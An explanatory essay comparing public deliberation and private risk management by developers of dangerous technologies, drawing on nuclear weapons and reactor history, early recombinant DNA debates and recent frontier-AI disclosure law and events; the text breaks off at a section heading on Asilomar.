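# Public debate or private management: how developers of dangerous technologies handle controversy

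## What must a developer of a dangerous technology decide about public debate?

Organisations that build nuclear weapons and reactors, engineered microbes, toxic products or powerful artificial intelligence can harm people who never asked for these technologies. They must decide how to handle the controversy their work provokes. One option is public deliberation, an open argument in which outsiders can see the reasons for a decision, challenge them and affect the outcome. Another is private management, in which the organisation decides internally what to tell the public about a risk, and how to present it, so as to limit opposition. Nuclear agencies, biologists and manufacturers faced this choice in the twentieth century. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face it now.

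The distinction between public debate and private management only partly matches the one between openness and secrecy. A company may publish a thousand pages about its product and still be skilfully managing the controversy, while a board that hears evidence in private may overrule the company that submitted it.

### What counts as deliberation

Much of what organisations call engagement involves no argument. In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer (2005) listed more than 100 methods of involving the public, from leaflets and hotlines to citizens' juries, and distinguished three kinds of engagement by the direction in which information flows. In public communication, it flows from the sponsor to the public, and the sponsor has no plan for replies except perhaps to record them. In consultation, it flows from the public to the sponsor, as when a survey collects opinions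 that people already hold, without any dialogue. They reserve the word "participation" for a two-way exchange, in which discussion can change minds on both sides.

An exchange with the public can still have no effect on the decision. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of involvement by how much power they give citizens. She called informing and consultation tokenism because they let citizens speak but give them no means of making the powerful heed what they say. One rung higher she put placation, where citizens advise but powerholders keep the right to decide. Rowe and Frewer, by contrast, give lay membership of an advisory committee as an example of active participation. The two schemes can therefore classify the same committee differently, because Arnstein's ranks it by how much power its lay members have. Public deliberation as defined above requires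 both dialogue and some effect on the outcome.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, used a stricter standard in its study of deliberative processes run by public authorities. Participants had to have accurate information and diverse perspectives, weigh trade-offs using shared criteria, and look for common ground to reach a group decision. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot study a question and make recommendations, fits this standard better than a dispute in the newspapers, though such a dispute can also expose a bad reason.

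The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) gives two reasons to involve people without technical training: describing a risk takes complex, value-laden judgements, and affected citizens may have essential information even when they lack expertise. On this view, experts cannot complete the description alone and then announce it.

### The four decisions

A developer that has found a hazard in its own work has four things to decide:

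1. whether to disclose that the hazard exists;
2. whether to publish the evidence about it and the reasons for going ahead;
3. whether outsiders can change the outcome;
4. whether to campaign for a favourable opinion.

An invented case shows how much each of them leaves open. A laboratory on the edge of a city wants to run a five-year vaccine research programme using a dangerous microbe. Its safety staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a serious accident will affect the city during the programme. They multiplied a 1 in 50 chance that the microbe escapes from its sealed cabinets by a 1 in 20 chance that the air filters then fail to stop it. One of the laboratory's engineers distrusts the filters and puts their chance of failure at 1 in 4, which would make the risk to the city 1 in 200.

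A developer can disclose a hazard and still tell people very little. A resident who hears only that "an accident here could reach the city" cannot tell whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. A statement such as "We work to the highest safety standards" does not disclose a hazard at all. The developer must also decide whom to tell. If it informs only the health ministry, the people living nearby still do not know of the danger.

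To publish the evidence, the laboratory would have to release the two component figures, the tests behind them and the engineer's objection. An outside specialist in air filters could then identify the figure that the estimate depends on most, which is impossible from the total alone. The reasons for going ahead are separate, because the calculation cannot establish that 1 in 1,000 is an acceptable risk to take for a vaccine, or that this city should bear it. A laboratory could release every test result without explaining why it thinks the risk is fair, or defend its decision at length while withholding the ventilation drawings because a saboteur could use them.

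The developer must also decide who makes the final decision. The laboratory might hold a public meeting and go ahead regardless of what it hears. It might set up a panel of residents to advise it. Or it might submit to the decision of a licensing board or a vote of the city council. A board with power over the outcome can set conditions as well as refuse permission. Suppose it lets the research go ahead if the laboratory installs a second bank of filters, and the two banks fail independently of each other. The risk then drops to 1 in 20,000 on the safety staff's figures (1/50 × 1/20 × 1/20), but only to 1 in 800 on the engineer's, so the board still has reason to ask who is right about the filters.

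The laboratory may also try to win people over. It can brief journalists, sponsor the science museum, or send its director to argue with opponents on local radio. This choice is independent of its other decisions. For example, the laboratory can advertise the vaccine while saying nothing about the risk of an accident.

### How the decisions come apart in practice

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier AI developers to publish their procedures for handling catastrophic risk and, whenever they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack without meaningful human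 oversight. Developers must also give the public a way to contact them, but the publication rules do not require them to answer, and they give readers no say over the release. Apart from the contact channel, this is what Rowe and Frewer call communication.

The law also lets developers remove passages from the documents they publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, so readers at least know that something is missing. They must also keep the full text for five years.

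Officials get some information that the public does not. Developers use powerful models internally as well as selling them, and they send confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of this information, but amendments removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

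Nearly the reverse happened in late 2026, when two developers withheld the details of their work and outsiders judged it anyway. On 5 December the AI developer Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

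*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter stayed secret for months while the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, which some may not have done. VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or give the grounds for rejecting them, so it is hard to tell how strong a check this is. If the account is right, though, outside judgement changed what the companies did without any public deliberation, and the public could see neither the evidence nor the argument.

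The companies and the government also tried to manage opinion during the episode. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how they issued coordinated statements to ease fears. Messages the week before had been so mixed that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was, and cryptocurrencies had plunged. One of the early warnings came from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who used social media to call for a response without releasing the evidence. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, he urged people not to ignore the problem, confirmed that it was a big deal, and added that "we can't give you all the details yet".

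### Secrecy, lying, emphasis and persuasion

People use the term "cover-up" for several kinds of conduct that deserve different verdicts. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition of keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information from reaching that person. By this definition, a laboratory that never bothered to estimate the chance of an accident has no estimate to keep secret, though it may be at fault in other ways. Bok holds that every lie needs justification but not every secret does.

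The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional account of lying, on which a person lies by telling someone something they believe is false, with the intention that it be believed. On this account, a laboratory that says nothing about the risk does not lie, because it makes no statement. Neither does a spokesperson who calls the city perfectly safe and sincerely but wrongly believes it. Some writers reject this account and say that withholding information with intent to deceive is also lying, but their view loses a useful distinction by making lying the same as intentional deception.

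A true statement can also deceive, and philosophers call it a palter when the speaker intends it to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The laboratory would palter if residents asked whether an accident could reach them and it replied, truthfully, that no resident had been harmed in 20 years. A rule against lying would not forbid that reply. California's law is broader and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

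Selective emphasis is harder to classify, because the person doing it may be sincere. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) considers a speaker who argues for a conclusion he believes is true and justified. The speaker leaves out accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against the conclusion, because he fears it would mislead. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Suppose the laboratory's director has looked into the engineer's figure of 1 in 4, thinks it mistaken, and drops it from her presentation because frightened residents would seize on it. She wants them to end up with a true belief, but she has made herself the sole judge of the engineer's objection, and nobody in the hall can find out if the engineer was right.

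Honest persuasion means giving people reasons that the speaker believes, along with the contrary evidence they would want to weigh, and leaving them free to reject the case. The director could show the residents both estimates and then argue as hard as she liked for 1 in 1,000. But the line between persuasion and manipulation is blurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but that the field lacks a well-supported theory to settle which disputed tactics are manipulative. For example, it is unclear whether it would be manipulative to show the residents a photograph of a sick child whom the vaccine might save.

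### The usual reasons on each side

Developers who want privacy most often cite security. Published details may help an attacker, and true information that creates danger by spreading is called an information hazard. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the cryptographic research and build on it. Competition is another reason, since rivals can copy what a company publishes. Liability is a third, though developers mention it less often. The laboratory's lawyers may prefer that nobody write "1 in 1,000" in a document that a court could read after an accident. Developers and officials also fear that the public will overreact. The official who assured Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food evidently had this in mind.

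The most practical argument for openness is that outsiders may catch errors the safety staff missed, as the filter specialist might. Anthropic and OpenAI used a similar principle to defend their own research, writing that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Another argument is that the residents would bear a risk they did not choose, and they cannot consent to a danger nobody has told them about. Some philosophers add a publicity test, which a policy passes only if its makers could openly state it and their reasons to the people it affects. Openness may also build trust. California's legislature declared in Senate Bill 53 that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", so competition is used as an argument on both sides.

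These reasons bear on different decisions. Security applies most directly to whether to publish technical details, though in the cryptography case even the existence of the weaknesses stayed secret for months. Fear of overreaction applies to whether to mention the hazard at all. Error correction requires published evidence and someone competent to read it but, unlike consent, could in principle work without giving the residents any power over the programme.

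## What did secrecy and publicity work do in the nuclear programmes?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, left the public out of every decision about it. President Roosevelt put the work under what officials called absolute secrecy, and many of the people working on it did not know they were making a bomb. Physicists had already begun withholding their papers on nuclear fission in 1939–40. On 1 June 1945, with Germany beaten and the bomb almost ready, the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

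### Scientists who objected from inside

Seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, answered within ten days. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described them as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic science was common knowledge and Soviet scientists could retrace the work. They expected an arms race once the world learned that the bomb existed, unless nations agreed to control it, and thought America would be badly placed in such a race because its people and industry were packed into a few large cities. An agreement would require trust, and a country that had built the weapon in secret and then dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade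 anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished.

Franck and colleagues also doubted that Americans would approve, because recent polls had found the public against using poison gas even if it would shorten the war with Japan. They inferred that the public might not support being the first to use the new weapon "if it could be enlightened as to the effect of atomic explosives". The inference was loose, and they conceded that people's special horror of gas was partly irrational. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reports that after the bombings Americans felt grateful for a quick end to the war but also deeply uneasy about the future. Because that gratitude came after the victory, it does not show what people would have chosen beforehand if they had known what the bomb would do to a city.

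Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If Japan fought on, the United States might still drop the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and public opinion at home, perhaps after an ultimatum. Much of the group's case for telling the public depended on the hope of a treaty. If leaders thought international control unlikely, the group advised against even a demonstration, because delaying it would lengthen the American lead.

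On 16 June the Interim Committee received contrary advice from its scientific panel, four physicists including Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer. In *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) suggested telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon in advance. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. If so, that was a reason to consult more people outside the secret committee they were advising.

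Compton had also attached a critical note to Franck's report. He objected that it ignored the lives the bomb might save, and that without the bomb's use in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would bring. Compton too wanted the world to understand the bomb, but he expected it to learn from seeing the bomb used. Stimson may never have read either man's view. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), when Franck came to deliver the report, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of Washington. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted most of the report, later remembered "a kind of soundproof wall".

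Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's group, tried to reach President Truman by petition. Szilard (1945), in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, first asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and gathered 59 signatures. He then softened the demand to win more support. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused.

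Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the army halted it at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and then did not forward it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Groves also allowed workers to know only what their own jobs required, so few of them knew enough to form an opinion about the bomb or sign a petition about it.

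Groves looked for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July 1945, while the petition was still circulating, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). The inquiry led to nothing. Less prominent signers may have fared worse. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, but that is weak evidence of retaliation on its own, since some stayed away for moral reasons.

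The public first read the Franck Report in May 1946, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, published a censored text. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) traced eight changes that the project's censors had demanded. Some concerned raw materials, about which the government did have secrets to protect, but others were political. The censors cut a passage saying that how the world first learned of the bomb might be of fateful importance, and another warning that a surprise attack could ruin the chances of international control. They reworded a remark that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". They also obliterated a sentence in which the scientists feared that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein could not read that sentence until he found an original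 copy in 2014, and he is still unsure of the word "nascent", but he is certain the sentence had no relevance to security.

These cuts mattered because Congress was then deciding who should control atomic energy. The War Department's bill implied military control, and its supporters hoped to pass it quickly. According to Mazuzan and Walker, atomic scientists and others demanded longer public hearings, after which the Senate set up a special committee and Congress created a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1946 scientists thus helped to change the law by arguing in public, after their secret memoranda of 1945 had achieved nothing. But the law also gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials and created a new category of secret information.

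### What officials prepared the public to hear

The project's leaders had been planning since 1944 for the period after the bomb's first use, and one part of their plans was called "Publicity". Wellerstein's *The Smyth Report* (2017) describes its components. Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T and a founder of corporate public relations, wrote the press statement for Truman to issue after the bombing. The project hired William Laurence of the *New York Times* to write articles, and officials encouraged other newspapers to use them as sources or copy them, so several newspapers that August might have carried the same official account. A dedicated office would handle questions from the press, officials and industry.

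The most unusual component was a book-length technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which the government released within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the project's senior scientific administrators, had proposed it to inform citizens. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* quotes Smyth's preface, which says that citizens have ultimate responsibility for policy and that "they can discharge such responsibilities wisely only if they are informed".

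Groves wrote in his foreword that the book also served to mark the limits of secrecy. The roughly half a million people who had worked on the project could talk about anything in the book, but had to assume that everything else was still secret under the Espionage Act. Groves feared that without a clear line, many small leaks would end the secrecy.

These purposes need not conflict, and Wellerstein sees no contradiction between them. Still, the security rules shaped what people learned. They allowed only material that was already known, fairly obvious or not really relevant to making a bomb. Basic physics met this standard more easily than chemistry or engineering, so Smyth's readers got the impression that physicists had done nearly everything. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz attributes this to the security rules and to Smyth's own interests as a physicist. The historian Jimena Canales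 suspects that officials wanted to keep people from associating the bomb with chemical weapons, but Wellerstein finds no document linking that worry to the book.

The timing was a more serious limitation. Bush and Conant had planned from the start to inform the public once the bomb had been dropped. Citizens could use Smyth's book to argue about the future control of atomic energy, as they did in 1946, but it came too late for them to debate whether to bomb Hiroshima.

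The planners had not prepared for radiation sickness. According to Wellerstein, the project's leaders expected blast and fire to kill anyone whom radiation would otherwise have made ill, so the Japanese reports of sickness surprised them. When an American newspaper carried such a report on 23 August 1945, Groves strongly denied it. He may have believed his denial, in which case it was not a lie on the traditional definition. But he and others kept trying to deny or suppress the reports, or to present them favourably, because they feared the news would create sympathy for the Japanese and turn people against the bomb. They would have had the same motive if they had known that every report was true.

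### The hydrogen bomb decision

More people had a say in the next major weapons decision, though still in secret. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether the country should rush to build a far more destructive hydrogen bomb. The committee unanimously advised against a crash programme. It also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. The AEC's commissioners, who now included Smyth, opposed the programme by three to two. Teller, the commissioner Lewis Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon campaigned for it behind the scenes. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defense and the AEC's chairman, met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, and announced that day that the work would go ahead.

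The public had known that the hydrogen bomb was under consideration only since November, when a senator mentioned it on television. Nobody published the case for or against it, and most members of Congress and most scientists had no part in the decision. The government consulted experts who disagreed with one another, but the scientists who lost the argument could not appeal to anyone else because they could not share their reasons with people who lacked clearance. In 1954, after a hearing that examined Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, the AEC revoked his security clearance.

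### Secrecy as protection from lawsuits

Officials could defend secrecy about weapons on grounds of national security, but they found it harder to explain why they kept medical experiments secret. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to examine thousands of government-sponsored experiments, and several hundred deliberate releases of radiation, between 1944 and 1974. The committee reported in October 1995.

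Doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, a senior medical officer recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients in December 1946. An AEC official refused in February, writing that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit". That July, the directors of the biology and health divisions at Argonne National Laboratory said publication would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused.

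In 1947 the AEC's general manager wrote that experiments on patients must offer some hope of benefiting them and must have their documented consent. Officials then applied the same conditions to declassification, so they could release an old experiment only if it had met them. None of the 17 plutonium injections carried out before the rule had met them, so an ethical standard became a reason to keep those experiments secret. The AEC barely circulated the standard even among its own researchers, so outsiders could not know that it existed or that anyone had broken it. A later and fuller plutonium report, on which many safety procedures relied, was not available to the public until 1971.

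ACHRE found that this was part of a pattern. AEC officials said publicly that only national security justified secrecy, but internally they also cited public relations and legal liability. When they had no grounds to formally classify information, they sometimes asked researchers to keep it from the press anyway. Some also deceived people. Staff who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure radioactive fallout used a cover story and told themselves that a partial truth was not active deceit.

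After about 1950 agencies seldom classified the existence of research on human subjects, and scientists published much of it. Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive tracer and were unlikely to have caused physical harm. ACHRE also accepted that governments must keep some secrets. It judged how they had done so by asking whether the rules of secrecy were clear and publicly known, whether they were reasonable, and whether officials obeyed them. The AEC's practice of withholding reports to avoid lawsuits fails the first test because it was unpublished, and the AEC's public statements show that it also failed the last.

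The committee's strongest judgement, quoted in *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995), was that the secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public had probably done more harm than the radiation. This was a considered opinion, since distrust and illness can't be measured on the same scale. But the committee had heard numerous witnesses say that the government placed too little value on an informed public, and some of them believed that officials had kept secrets from Americans rather than from the enemy. Soldiers and civilians exposed in weapons tests still wondered in 1995 whether they had been told everything, and the committee often could not tell them because the records had gaps.

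### The worst reactor accident

The AEC had another reason to worry about public opinion. A 1954 law had made it responsible for promoting nuclear power and for regulating its safety. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per accident. Congress therefore considered adding $500 million of government cover, in what became the Price-Anderson Act, and asked the AEC how bad an accident could be.

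Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory replied in March 1957 with a study known as WASH-740. They estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. They called such an accident exceedingly unlikely, but their odds of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year were only an educated guess. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, notes that Congress passed the act with little debate. The total cover of $560 million equalled 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage.

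The law needed renewing by 1967. In 1964 Congressman Chet Holifield asked the AEC, almost in passing, to update the study first. The AEC officials who supervised the update agreed to be objective, but they also wanted to avoid "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear power, and "under-pessimism", which might look like a whitewash. The results were worse than in 1957, mainly because the new reactors were larger, though some of the officials had expected them to be better. The Brookhaven team assumed that every safety system failed and the containment building broke open, and found that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania and do $17 billion of damage.

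One estimate by the scientists working on the 1965 update of WASH-740 was 45,000 deaths. They soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because they considered the figures too uncertain and sure to provoke an emotional reaction. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* nevertheless gives 45,000 deaths and 100,000 injuries as the update's findings, without mentioning that decision.

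Officials hoped to offset these consequences with a reassuringly low probability. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation, which looked at 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) and reported with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. A standard calculation gives this figure for any record of that length without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years safely is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to about 5 per cent when p is 1 in 500. The estimate therefore reflected how little experience anyone had. The analysts suspected that the true risk was lower, and it might have been thousands of times lower, but the record could not show it. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that publishing this limit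 would have meant telling readers that a country with 1,000 reactors could expect up to two major accidents a year.

A second method, which relied partly on expert judgement, gave odds so tiny that the AEC's own staff considered them useless.

The AEC needed a frightening worst case to persuade Congress that the industry still required government insurance, but the same worst case would help opponents of new reactors. Clifford Beck, the official in charge, proposed a short summary without numbers, followed some months later by a detailed report. He gave a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, but not the public, a chance to comment on the drafts, and its members urged the AEC not to publish the results.

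The AEC was considering reactors near big cities because it trusted their safety systems, while telling Congress that companies could not insure themselves against those systems failing. One commissioner, the lawyer John Palfrey, saw how this would look. He told his colleagues that the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish, but his colleagues disagreed and he gave way.

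On 18 June 1965 the AEC told Congress in a two-page letter that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957 but that the damage could be "substantially more". It gave no figures for either. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report that the Brookhaven study existed. When David Pesonen, a campaigner against reactors, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was arguably true, since the AEC had never turned the drafts into a final report, but it was a clear case of a palter because it led Pesonen away from the study he was asking about.

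The AEC had meanwhile reached an informal understanding with the coal industry, its main rival. Coal's representatives would stop criticising nuclear safety, and the AEC would stop criticising coal's air pollution. Both criticisms had merit, and the public lost two well-informed critics. Congress renewed the insurance law for ten years.

### Was it a cover-up?

In October 1965, Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the update. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska later asked for it, and the AEC refused but promised a new study. It released the update in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, threatened to sue.

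Campaigners saw this as a cover-up. In *The cult of the atom*, Ford drew on documents that he and colleagues at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. According to Ford, AEC officials suppressed alarming findings from their own experts, pressed those experts to keep quiet and went on licensing ever larger reactors while reassuring the public.

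Walker and Wellock, both historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work in 1975, give a milder account. Walker, who says the NRC placed no restrictions on his work, writes that the AEC suppressed the figures and was deceptive about the study's existence, and calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". But he finds that the letter to Congress summarised the conclusions accurately, if delicately, and that scientists and engineers lost no vital insight into reactor safety. Wellock writes that the update was unpublished "but it was not secret", because people in the industry and its critics knew about it.

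The two accounts disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Walker's own evidence supports the charge of suppression, but it gives less support to the claim that officials silenced the authors, because the Brookhaven team kept its assumptions when AEC staff argued against them. The campaigners have also overstated their case at times. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that the AEC kept the original 1957 study from the public until 1973. Both historians show that opponents of nuclear power had been quoting the study for years before then, so Lochbaum has probably confused it with the update.

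Even so, Walker's point that specialists lost little is a weak defence. People living near a proposed reactor had no use for new engineering insights, but they might have found Palfrey's argument about who was bearing the risk useful, and nobody outside the AEC could hear it. The AEC also failed to avoid the controversy it feared. By 1973 it had to explain both the worst-case figures and its own silence.

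### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC responded to the release with another study. In 1972 it had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the consequences of reactor accidents and their probability. His team diagrammed how pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could fail, put a probability on each failure, and combined these to find the chance of each sequence of failures that could lead to disaster.

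Wellock shows that the commissioners wanted Rasmussen's reactor safety study partly as publicity. The AEC's general manager hoped it would make people forget WASH-740. Ramey, who feared another embarrassment, added a section comparing reactors with cars and aircraft, and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The commission fully backed the study in May 1973, once Rasmussen had roughly estimated the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects at one in a million. That September, with most of the detailed work still ahead, he told Congress he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

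The August 1974 draft surprised its authors. They still expected most accidents to have small consequences, but they now estimated the yearly chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor, nearly 60 times the familiar figure of one in a million. The danger came more from small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several systems together than from the spectacular failures that designers had planned for.

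Little of this surprise reached the public. When the NRC published the final study in October 1975, it announced in a press release that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in an accident there. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and Congressman Morris Udall complained in particular about the study's executive summary. The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Its members came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute, so neither side could easily dismiss the group.

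The reviewers praised the study's method and called the study the most complete picture of accident probabilities available. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were confident that it greatly understated the uncertainty. They concluded that the executive summary described the contents poorly and made reactors look safer, compared with other risks, than the work justified. Lewis thought the summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe. The reviewers also found that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some cogent criticisms of the draft, even though the NRC had boasted of considering more than 1,800 pages of comments.

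The NRC accepted all this. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. A few days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* described the reversal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. The industry disputed part of the verdict. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the consulting firm Science Applications argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but agreed that the margins of error were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

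Outside review had therefore caught a real fault, but it also made staff wary of using the method at all. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) quotes a former official who remembered a "chilling effect on the staff". Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and operator error as major sources of risk. The NRC went back to the body of the study, which the publicity had mostly left out, and began to apply its findings in regulation.

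## What happened when biologists took their own risks to the public?

Unlike officials in the nuclear programmes, who rarely volunteered bad news, a group of molecular biologists announced in the early 1970s that their own research might be dangerous, before it had harmed anyone. The research involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They can then put the new molecule into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

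### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing one of the first such experiments in 1971. He planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York state. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object.

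Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, for most of the controversy. He also reports that Pollack complained to his students that nobody should do the first, messiest experiments in secret and then present everyone with the result at a press conference.

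Berg asked other colleagues what they thought, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment. He also asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended the meeting in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers did not invite the press, but they published the proceedings, which include a blunt exchange about putting other people at risk. Francis Black of Yale suggested that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the experiments and would not share in the fame.

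The worry about recombinant DNA itself became public that summer. At a conference in New Hampshire in June, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it far easier to join DNA from different sources. The participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to publish their request. The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if the group had any courage, it would ask other scientists to hold off.

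A group of biologists made their concerns public at a press conference on 18 July 1974. In a letter, they asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or make harmless strains produce toxins, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The group had no power to enforce these requests. Some scientists thought the pause unnecessary, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed it.

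### How open was Asilomar?

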